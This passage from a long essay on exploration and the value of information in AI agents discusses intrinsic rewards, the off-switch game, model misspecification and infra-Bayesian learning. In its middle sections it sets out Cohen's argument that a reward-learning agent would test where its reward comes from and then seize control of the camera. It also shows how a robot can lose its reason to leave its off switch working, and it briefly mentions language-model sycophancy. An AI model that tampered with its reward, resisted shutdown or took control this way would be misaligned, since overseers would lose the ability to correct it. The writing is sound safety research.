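An agent may also have to choose between information and influence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. An agent that starts the machine must permanently choose one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes blank. In play mode, the display stays on and shows a digit, which the agent can change by pressing buttons, and a colour, which varies at random. In either mode, the agent notices if the alarm rings. The agent already knows how the display works, so playing with the display teaches it nothing about the machine.

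To compare how much two policies learn, Viteri and his co-authors ask whether someone could use one policy's records to produce the records the other would have collected in the same world. The person may use random numbers but can't collect more data. This is close to Blackwell's way of comparing experiments.

By this standard, inspection is strictly better than play. An agent that inspects has records of the startup answer and the alarm's behaviour, and anyone can imitate the display by tossing coins. No one can reconstruct the startup answer from the records of an agent that plays, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later. If an agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error in reconstructing the startup answer is (1 − s)/2. For an agent that never inspects, this is 1/2, the same as guessing by coin toss.

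This standard is strict because it depends on the worst possible world. Viteri and colleagues also give the agent a prior, with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. After ten silent opportunities, the chance that it will ever ring is only 1 in 1,025. An agent that can wait therefore loses little on average by choosing play. Inspection matters much more to an agent that must decide immediately, for instance, whether to leave the building, because without inspecting it has only an even chance of being right about the alarm.

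#### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how much influence an agent's actions can have on what it later observes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. If A is a sequence of actions and O is the observation that follows, empowerment is

max [H(O) − H(O | A)],

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions at random. H(O) is the entropy of the observation, or how uncertain it is in bits, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the agent did. A working light switch gives an agent one bit of empowerment over a lamp, and a broken switch gives it none.

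In play mode, the display can show four combinations of digit and colour. If the agent presses buttons at random, all four are equally likely, so the entropy is two bits. Knowing which button the agent pressed leaves only the colour uncertain, which is one bit. The agent's empowerment over the display is the difference, one bit. It is zero when the display is blank or when the observation comes from the alarm, which no button affects.

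An agent that maximizes its average empowerment over time, or the discounted total at any discount rate, will therefore always choose play mode. It gains the ability to change a digit but gives up the only useful information the machine offers at startup.

Play clearly gives the agent more control and less information than inspection, but the control is trivial. Empowerment counts every visible effect equally, so changing a digit is worth as much as locking a door. Each mode gives the agent options that the other doesn't. An agent that wanted to leave before the alarm rang would choose inspection, while one that wanted to display a particular digit would choose play. The example shows that a designer can't rely on empowerment to produce learning, but it doesn't show that an agent seeking power over people would neglect information about them.

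#### Rewards for surprise and novelty

Some designers reward an agent for observations that it finds hard to predict. A common measure is −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the agent had assigned to what it observed. The startup symbol gives an expected reward of two bits in both modes. After that, the agent earns one bit each time it sees the colour in play mode, because it cannot predict a fair coin, and nothing for the blank display in inspection mode. The reward for surprise therefore favours play at every discount rate.

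Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, help to explain why rewards for varied observations often produce useful exploration anyway. They compare an agent that maximizes expected reward with one that tries to make its future observations match a desired range. If that range is broad, the second agent has to keep its observations varied. The entropy of its observations is the sum of two parts:

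entropy of observations = expected information gain + remaining noise.

An agent that seeks variety therefore gets credit for both learning and noise. Each colour on the alarm machine's display contributes one bit of noise and no information gain. An agent that maximizes expected reward gets no credit for either, although it may still explore, as in the example with the two arms.

Another common method rewards the agent for seeing things it has rarely seen before. In the version that Viteri and colleagues analyse, a symbol that has appeared N times earns the agent a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) the next time it appears. An agent in inspection mode only ever sees at most two symbols other than zero, one at startup and one if the alarm rings. Over 64 steps, its bonuses add up to at most about 16, while an agent in play mode can collect about 23 by repeatedly pressing one button.

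Every policy that maximizes this bonus provably skips inspection if the agent counts its rewards over 64 steps or more. The true threshold may be lower, because 64 was chosen to make the proof convenient. Over an infinite future, every policy's total is infinite and its average per step is zero, so all policies tie on both measures.

#### Rewards that track what the agent learns

Rewards for changes in belief do better on the alarm machine, but some have another flaw. Suppose an agent considers 16 worlds equally likely, each a different combination of four unknown bits. It can either learn all four bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. This is how much it would earn in total under different rewards:

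| Reward for each change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |

An agent rewarded for the absolute size of each change prefers to learn less, because three smaller changes add up to more than one large one. It still makes this choice with a discount rate of 0.9 or more.

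Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain and the Brier reward increase with every real improvement in what the agent can learn, if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a positive prior probability, and the agent doesn't discount later rewards. With infinitely many worlds, real improvements may not raise the total. On the alarm machine, both modes eventually yield two bits of information on average, because an agent that keeps watching becomes almost certain of the answer. If the agent discounts later rewards at all, or counts them only up to some finite time, inspection earns more of both rewards.

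The paper also constructs a score that works for any set of worlds. The score uses a list of experiments the agent could have run and subtracts a penalty for each one, which is larger the worse the agent's records are as a replacement for that experiment. No general algorithm can calculate this score, so it is mainly useful as a standard for judging other rewards. In 18 of 22 small examples, a simplified version led to lower errors on longer experiments than the Brier reward did, but the researchers designed the comparison after looking at these examples. They also say that AI assistants contributed to the proofs, but the main results about the alarm are simple enough to check by hand.

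### Testing where reward comes from

The alarm machine's designers made the agent choose between learning and influence. In other cases, an agent might experiment to find out what it would gain by taking control. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced agent that learns from rewards would probably run such an experiment on the source of its own reward, unless its designers took special care to prevent it.

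Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn to improve the world.

At least two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always matched, so more ordinary experience won't show which hypothesis is right. But the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will reject the hypothesis about the box. Under the remaining hypothesis, the best plan is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody ever interferes.

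Cohen sets out these assumptions:

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out finding the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. It can test the question at little cost.
5. It can gain the kind of control that would secure its reward.

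The further ahead the agent looks, the less initial doubt it needs for the test to be worthwhile. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step by improving the world, and would earn 1 per step by controlling the camera if the camera hypothesis is right. The test takes one step, during which the agent forgoes the 0.6 it would otherwise earn. If it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of p and has N steps left, the expected gain from the test is about 0.4 × p × N. With 1,000 steps left, the test is worthwhile if p is more than about 0.15 per cent. With five steps left, p must be more than 30 per cent.

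The agent must also be able to act on what it finds. If it tries to take control and fails, people may shut it down, leaving it with no reward. If it earns 0.6 per step by honest work, it should attempt a takeover only if it expects to succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, and if it earns 0.95, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. An agent that couldn't take over might learn exactly where its reward came from and still carry on with its work.

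The free-answer test clearly shows that the experiment with the paper is a way of gathering information but the takeover of the camera is not. If someone told the agent that its reward came from the camera, it would have no reason to run the experiment but would still want to control the camera. Withholding the information wouldn't make the agent safe either, because it could work out the answer for itself.

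Some simpler learners have exploited the way they receive reward. Thorstad mentions an agent that earned reward for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes rats that could directly increase their feeling of reward through an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. The same paper points out that a reward program can learn from human feedback, so an agent could influence the program by influencing the feedback. These examples make the incentive believable, but they don't show an agent forming theories about its reward and designing an experiment to choose between them.

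#### Objections to the argument

Cohen doesn't expect the argument to apply to every agent. A chess program could in theory have a hypothesis about the computer that evaluates its games and the people who own that computer. But "I get a reward when I win" is so much simpler that a rational agent wouldn't test the alternative. Chess moves would also give the program few ways to run a test. The argument applies best to an agent that already has to understand computers, cameras and people to do its job.

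Designers might try to teach an agent that a reward from a covered camera doesn't count by occasionally covering the camera and pressing a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. But the agent could still consider a slightly more complicated version of the camera hypothesis, in which reward is the number the camera records unless someone presses the button. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether designers could add enough complications to stop an agent from considering the hypothesis at all.

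One of the podcast's hosts suggested that an agent clever enough to take over the world would find it easier to change its own code or memory. Cohen replied that this wouldn't be enough, because someone could still switch the agent off the next day. He also thinks that an agent whose reward was already secure would avoid tampering with its own computer in case it broke something. But it might still use all available resources to protect the camera. Unless its designers gave it a reason to save energy, even cutting the risk of failure from one in a million to one in ten million would seem worthwhile.

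The most important objection is that an agent trained with rewards might not want reward. Training strengthens behaviour that brings reward, which might produce an agent that wants to improve the world, or just one that has useful habits. Such an agent would have no reason to cover the camera that determines its reward, even if it understood the camera perfectly. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips would still want to make them after learning that its reward comes from a camera.

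Cohen also stresses that designers can break his assumptions. He says he has designed an agent that doesn't plan in the way the second assumption requires, and the interview also covers short-sighted, risk-averse and imitating agents. In an article for The Decoder, however, he and Hutter concluded that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This follows only for agents that satisfy all the assumptions. The value-of-information theorem supports the step from doubt to an experiment well, but it is much less certain that an agent that knows about the camera would go on to take over the world.

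### When information is a reason to leave people in charge

The agent in Cohen's argument tries to maximize its reward signal. An agent that instead treats people's decisions as evidence about what they want may have a reason to leave those people in control.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose goal is to serve a human but which isn't certain what she wants. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

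*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the off-switch game as a game of incomplete information. The action's value is random, and only the human knows it. The robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a well-informed human will allow the action when it is worth 10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, the same amount it would gain from being told the action's value before deciding.

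Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result requires the human's choice to depend on the action's value. If a random event such as lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off, waiting would be worth 1, while acting at once would be worth 2. The robot would then have a reason to protect itself.

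#### Certainty and human error

A robot that is certain of an action's value has nothing to learn from the human's decision. If it knows that the action is worth 10, it expects 10 whether it acts or waits for a perfectly rational human to decide. If the human might switch it off by mistake, acting is the better choice.

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε in either case. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, waiting has an expected value of 10p − 10ε and acting has an expected value of 20p − 10.

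| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Robot waits if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never strictly better |

In this example, a robot that favours acting will wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. This may be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that overrates its own judgment would treat a competent adult the same way.

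Human mistakes may be more common when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, she would wrongly block an action worth 10 about 12 per cent of the time, and one worth 1 about 45 per cent of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is better than its best alternative by

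σ² × R − |μ| × C.

Here R is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it equally often but at random.

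Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what the human wants won't know which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that exaggerating it does more damage when the robot has more actions to choose from. Designers may therefore have to choose between a more useful robot and one with a stronger reason to accept correction.

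#### Learning from someone or something else

The off-switch game assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Suppose the robot in the original example could read the human's private records and learn with 90 per cent accuracy whether the action was good, and suppose the human were wrong 15 per cent of the time. If the records suggested that the action was good, the probability that it was good would rise from 60 to about 93 per cent, and the robot would do better to act than to ask. If they suggested that it was bad, the probability would fall to about 14 per cent, and the robot would do slightly better to give up the action than to ask. Either way, the robot would have no reason to consult the human after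 reading the records, so she could lose her influence because it had become better informed about her.

Arbital describes a more general version of this difficulty, the problem of *fully updated deference*. A robot that defers to people to learn what they want will have less reason to defer as it learns. Once it has learned all it can from them, waiting for their decision no longer helps, even if it is still uncertain, so it will act on its best estimate. If that estimate is correct, the result may be good for the human, even if she objects. But if the robot started with a mistaken set of possible preferences, it could become confident in the wrong one and resist her attempts to correct it. Ryan Carey has constructed examples in which a robot loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because its designers misspecified the possible reward functions.

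The robot's deference therefore fails the free-answer test, which should worry its designers. If someone told the robot exactly what the human wanted, it would have no reason of its own to keep the off switch working. Designers who want people to keep control after that point would have to make the robot value human control for some reason other than the information it provides.

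## What happens when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses?

A robot that starts with the wrong set of possible human preferences can become confident in a wrong one, and the same can happen with any other kind of belief. A learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, and *misspecified* if it isn't. The value-of-information theorem still holds in a misspecified problem, but only as a claim about what the agent expects. The agent uses its own hypotheses to calculate what a test is worth, so it ignores anything it might gain if they were all wrong.

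Suppose a robot can pull either a safe arm, which produces a paperclip half the time, or a second arm. The robot is certain that the second arm produces one either 30 or 40 per cent of the time, and it considers the two rates equally likely. The true rate is 80 per cent. The robot expects to gain nothing from finding out which hypothesis is right, because it would pull the safe arm in either case. So it will pull the safe arm forever, and make an average of 0.3 fewer paperclips per pull than it would with the second arm.

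The Bayes-optimal agent that stopped testing after step 100 could also miss a better action, but it had given some probability to that action being better and judged that another test would lose more reward than it was expected to gain. This robot gives the truth zero probability, so it wouldn't give up any reward for a test, however many pulls it had left.

Forcing the robot to explore doesn't help either. If it pulls the second arm ten times and succeeds eight times, that result is 7.3 times as likely at a success rate of 40 per cent as at 30 per cent. The probability of the 40 per cent hypothesis therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88. After 80 successes in 100 pulls, the odds in favour of the 40 per cent hypothesis are about 450 million to one, but the robot still goes back to the safe arm.

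### Where beliefs go

Bayes' rule only compares an agent's hypotheses with one another. The usual measure of how badly a hypothesis fits is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

Σₓ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where p(x) is the true probability of result x and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero for a perfect fit. For the second arm, it is 0.48 bits per pull for the 40 per cent hypothesis and 0.77 bits for the 30 per cent one. The difference of 0.29 bits is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the better hypothesis, so the odds in its favour double about every three and a half pulls.

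*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters.

Berk also showed that beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent thinks it lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Both hypotheses fit equally badly. Each head triples the odds in favour of three quarters, and each tail divides them by three. At some point heads will be ten ahead of tails, and the agent will put the odds of three quarters at 59,049 to one. Later, tails will be ten ahead, the agent will be just as sure of one quarter, and its beliefs will keep swinging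 like this forever.

The best available hypothesis may be good enough. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the agent's probability for heads approaches a half, which is the right frequency, though the agent misses the pattern. If the coin instead gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent does much worse. After the eight tails, it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65 per cent, and the next sixteen flips are all heads. It makes the same mistake at the end of every run, and each one takes longer to correct.

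### Can an agent include the truth?

Gelb argues that agents in the real world can't avoid misspecification. An agent can't learn if it treats every conceivable environment as equally possible, so it has to start with a limited set. The real world also contains the agent's own hardware and often other agents that are modelling it, so a complete description would have to include something at least as complex as the agent.

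A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that an agent must be able to simulate the world in order to learn about it. In the commenter's example, a machine takes a network of points and returns the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to each other or the largest group with no connections between them. Both are extremely hard to calculate for large networks. But an agent can tell which machine it has by submitting a network of n points that are all connected to each other, because the first machine will return n and the second will return 1. A well-chosen experiment can therefore distinguish hypotheses that the agent couldn't simulate. The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples, and that nobody could write down a set of hypotheses that was feasible to learn and also contained an exact description of the universe.

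Both points seem right, but to choose well between two arms, an agent needs only a hypothesis that is accurate about the facts its choice depends on, not an exact description of the universe. The robot's problem is that its hypotheses are wrong about the fact its choice depends on.

### When actions and beliefs support each other

Berk's agent only observes, but most agents affect which data they see. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) defines an equilibrium for such agents. In it, the agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the hypotheses that best fit the data that strategy produces. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if agents who care only about their immediate payoff settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

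The robot that always pulls the safe arm is in such an equilibrium. It predicts the safe arm's results correctly and collects no data about the other arm, so both of its hypotheses fit the data perfectly.

An agent can also get stuck while using all its options. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticizes him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. But students who do unusually badly tend to do better next time, and those who do unusually well tend to do worse. The instructor doesn't realize this and attributes the changes to her feedback.

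Suppose she starts by praising every above-average performance and criticizing the rest. On average, students improve by 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise, so she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. She also dislikes criticizing good work, and the better the work, the more she dislikes it. Suppose that for a performance one standard deviation above average, this dislike offsets 1.8 standard deviations of supposed benefit from criticism. She will then criticize everything up to about 0.9 standard deviations above average. The new data make praise look even worse, because only the best performances now receive it. She ends up criticizing all but the top 16 per cent of performances, convinced that praise makes students worse by 1.5 standard deviations.

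She could correct this by tossing a coin to decide whom to praise. Both groups would then show no change on average, and she would learn that her feedback makes no difference. But she already has plenty of data on praise and criticism, and under her theory that data settles the question, so she sees no reason to run the experiment.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a broader version of this idea to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. In their account, a model agrees with users who are wrong because it can't distinguish approval from accuracy, and the approval it receives then confirms its belief that agreeing is right. They report that experiments on six model families match their predictions. But their theory treats a language model as an agent that picks the best action given its beliefs about the world. A model might also agree with users because training rewarded agreement, without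 having any beliefs about why it was rewarded.

### When beliefs never settle

In the examples with the robot and the instructor, the agent explores too little or in the wrong way, but misspecification can also make an agent explore forever without learning anything useful. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) gives the example of a seller who can set a low, middle or high price. She believes her customers are either sensitive or insensitive to price, but they are actually insensitive at low prices and sensitive at high ones. The table shows her average profit on a normalized scale, so a negative number doesn't necessarily mean a loss.

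| Price | If customers are sensitive | If customers are insensitive | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| High | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |

When the seller charges the high price, her profit of −1.3 is closer to the −3 she expects if customers are sensitive than to the 1 she expects if they are insensitive. She comes to believe that they are sensitive and lowers the price. At the low price, she earns the same profit but takes it as evidence that customers are insensitive, so she raises the price again. She learns nothing from the middle price, because she expects the same profit from it under both hypotheses.

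An impatient seller eventually becomes unsure enough to choose the middle price, and then stays there because she learns nothing more. A patient seller never chooses it, because she expects a little more testing to show her how to earn 1 from then on, so she moves between the high and low prices forever. Her average profit is −1.3, compared with −0.3 for the impatient seller once she has settled. A seller is patient enough to keep testing if her discount rate is below 6/σ², where σ measures the noise in profits, so noisier profits require more patience.

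If one of the seller's hypotheses were true, a sufficiently patient seller would instead settle on the best price with probability 1. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that beliefs always settle if the same hypothesis is closer to the truth for every action. With two hypotheses, beliefs fail to settle when the best action under each hypothesis produces evidence for the other and the agent never chooses an uninformative action.

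Settled beliefs can still lead to a bad choice. Fudenberg and colleagues consider an agent with a safe arm and a risky one, which it believes has either a high or a low average payoff. If the true average is closer to the low value, the agent is certain to eventually abandon the risky arm for good. Suppose the safe arm pays 0.5 and the agent thinks the risky arm pays either 0.9 or 0.2 on average. If the risky arm actually averages 0.54, the agent will abandon it even though it pays more than the safe one, because 0.54 is closer to 0.2 than to 0.9.

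An agent may also keep making a serious mistake even after seeing its results. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, a monopolist can charge 2, which sells 34 units on average and earns 68, or 10, which sells 2 units and earns 20. He considers only demand curves that are too flat to fit both sales figures. In the only equilibrium, he charges 10 one time in 36, because his best-fitting curve predicts revenue of about 67 at either price. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) later showed in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that only a narrower class of equilibria, which they call uniform, can be long-run outcomes.

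### Does this make advanced agents less likely to explore?

Misspecification weakens the prediction that advanced agents will explore, because an agent can see no value in the experiment that would expose its error. The formal guarantees for agents such as Inq don't solve this problem, since they assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and no practical agent can consider every computable environment.

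The prediction is stronger for an agent that doubts its own models. Suppose the robot choosing between the two arms assigns a 1 per cent probability to having misunderstood the second arm, in which case any success rate is equally likely. Suppose also that a test would reveal the true rate but take as long as one pull, so the robot would forgo half a paperclip on average. If the robot has misunderstood the arm, the rate is above 50 per cent half the time, by an average of 25 percentage points. Knowing the rate would therefore gain the robot an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.00125 paperclips per later pull, so the test is worthwhile if the robot has more than 400 pulls left.

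The reserve also lets the robot learn from what it sees. If the second arm succeeds on eight of every ten pulls, the probability that the robot has misunderstood it rises from 1 per cent to 13 per cent after ten pulls, 78 per cent after twenty and 99 per cent after thirty. By the twentieth pull, the robot expects more from the second arm than from the safe one.

This works because the reserve includes the true rate, which in effect makes the problem realizable again. An agent can't cover every possible surprise this way, and it still has to assume something about what surprises are like. If the robot assumed that any unforeseen success rate would be below 50 per cent, the test would again be worth nothing. An agent that expects surprises to be mostly disasters may explore less than one that expects no surprises.

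Another remedy is for the agent to test its predictions as well as compare its hypotheses. If the second arm really succeeded 40 per cent of the time, there would be only a 1.2 per cent chance of eight or more successes in ten pulls, and about a 0.03 per cent chance of sixteen or more in twenty. A robot that checked this would soon see that the hypothesis it favoured was wrong, even though its only alternative was worse. But it would have to pull the second arm to find this out, because its predictions about the safe arm all come true.

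Fudenberg and colleagues consider the objection that their seller would notice her beliefs cycling and question her model. They answer that every sequence of profits is possible under her hypotheses, so a strict Bayesian never has to reject those hypotheses. They add that their analysis could also describe what happens before a less strict agent tests its model and gives it up.

An advanced agent will probably have some checks of this kind, because developers want systems that recover from mistakes, and an agent that never questioned its assumptions would often fail in new situations. It could also learn from other agents that had pulled the second arm. But the value-of-information theorem doesn't guarantee any of this, because it gives an agent a reason to investigate only questions it considers open. Whether the agent also investigates questions it considers settled depends on how its designers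 or training taught it to treat its own errors.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, an attempt to deal with the problem directly. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a framework for non-realizability in reinforcement learning. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave others open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case, the same rule that made the bettor with the two urns avoid information.

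Gelb illustrates the difference with two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A very good predictor called Omega chooses one to ask, and the player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance and expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But Omega picks a question Bob will get wrong whenever it can, which is three times in four, so Bob loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses. The worst case for any bet is a loss, so she refuses to play. Bob could also protect himself if his prior included the hypothesis that Omega chooses questions to beat him, but Ingrid avoids the loss without having to think of that hypothesis.

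The worst-case rule can also remove the incentive to explore. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple agent of this kind that chooses between two arms. The first arm's success rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent and the second's anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, and both could change at every step for unknown reasons. The agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average success rate of at least 40 per cent. It would do so even if the first arm kept succeeding more often, because an adversary might be making that arm look attractive. This makes sense if past results don't help predict future ones, but it would be wasteful if the arms were stable.

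In another experiment, Aryal and colleagues gave one arm a success rate of 70 per cent and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, the 70 per cent arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares this agent with a Bayesian agent that always took the action with the highest expected value.

| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
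|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution prevented many catastrophes when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong, but it led to high regret when the world was safe. A regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times in a safe world. The test also provides little evidence about missing hypotheses, because even the worst Bayesian prior gave risky worlds a 1 per cent chance.

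Infra-Bayesian agents can still explore if they are unsure which of several sets of distributions is correct. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies agents that don't know which set describes each arm. Her algorithm builds on *upper confidence bound* methods, which choose the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The agent then either does well because the estimate was right or gets evidence that lowers it. Such an agent explores because it is optimistic about which set is correct, but it remains cautious about what might happen within each set.

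Suppose the robot thinks that the second arm's success rate varies unpredictably, either between 30 and 40 per cent or between 60 and 90 per cent. The safe arm's 50 per cent beats the worst case of the first set but not of the second, so finding out which set is right could change the robot's choice. If it tests the arm and sees a success rate of 80 per cent, it can switch without knowing why the rate varies. But if it started with a single set running from 30 to 90 per cent, the worst case would always be 30 per cent, and no test would make it switch. Whether the framework favours testing or caution therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer treats as learnable.

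*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that even a successful learner of this kind is judged against the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, not against the best action in the actual environment. For example, if a third arm always succeeded 65 per cent of the time, the robot would prefer it to the second arm, whose rate might fall to 60 per cent. If the second arm in fact kept succeeding 80 per cent of the time, the robot would get 0.15 fewer paperclips per pull, but this standard wouldn't count that as a loss.

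One of the agent's sets must also contain the true environment. This condition is much easier to meet than having an exact hypothesis, but it can still fail. If the robot's only two sets covered success rates of 20 to 30 per cent and 30 to 40 per cent, it would again see no reason to test the arm that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

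## Do trained AI systems explore in the way the theory predicts?

The agents in the previous sections have hypotheses and priors that somebody wrote down, but most modern AI systems do not. Their developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its score, usually without specifying how much it should explore. If the theory describes such systems, they should explore more when they have more time to use what they learn, and stop once the information is no longer worth what they give up to get it.

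The clearest tests use small tasks for which researchers can calculate the best policy. Tests of language models cover systems people actually use, but they are harder to interpret because nobody knows such a model's exact beliefs or objective.

### Networks that learned to explore from reward

In *meta-learning*, developers train one network on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one. A program picks a task at random, and the network has to work out which one it is while collecting reward. The network has a memory, so its later choices can depend on what it has seen.

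The robot with two arms shows how this can teach exploration. Suppose its designers train a network on millions of four-pull games. One arm has a 60 per cent success rate in every game, while the other has a new success rate each game, with every rate equally likely. As before, a network that explores sensibly averages 2.433 paperclips per game and one that never explores averages 2.4, so training that rewards only paperclips slightly favours exploration. In three-pull games, where exploring isn't worthwhile, the same training would discourage it.

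The mix of training tasks acts as the prior. A network that gets the highest possible average reward across those tasks must do as well as a Bayes-optimal agent with that prior, because both maximize the same average.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested how close trained networks come to optimal behaviour on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, each lasting 20 steps. They trained the bandit networks to collect as much discounted reward as possible, with no separate reward for curiosity. Averaged over ten trained networks per task, these networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from agents that followed the exact solution, calculated with Gittins's method.

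Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained networks' memory with that of a Bayes-optimal agent, which in the simplest bandit task has to store only how often each arm has succeeded and failed. They trained another network to translate one agent's memory into the other's, and found that the translated memories led to similar behaviour. This suggests that the trained networks stored much the same information as the Bayes-optimal agent. Similarity between the memories themselves is weaker evidence, because untrained networks often matched about as well on that measure.

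The match in the bandit tasks is in rewards, not individual choices. Several policies can be equally good, so the researchers compared the agents' rewards. This comparison barely shows differences in behaviour that have little effect on reward. In the four-pull game, for example, a network that never explored would still get more than 98 per cent of the best possible average reward.

The test tasks also came from the same mix as the training tasks. If the second arm had been worse in every training game, the network would have learned to ignore it. Like the robot whose hypotheses were both wrong, the network might then have kept ignoring that arm in a game where it was better.

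Designers can also train agents for something other than average reward. *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, a 2022 follow-up, notes that a Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent to risk and treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew exactly how uncertain it was. It changes the training procedure to make agents sensitive to risk or to their own lack of knowledge. Such agents may explore quite differently, since risk aversion can be a reason to avoid even free information. So these experiments support the theory well for small networks with familiar tasks and a suitable training objective, but they don't show that training in general produces Bayes-optimal explorers.

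### Language models on bandit problems

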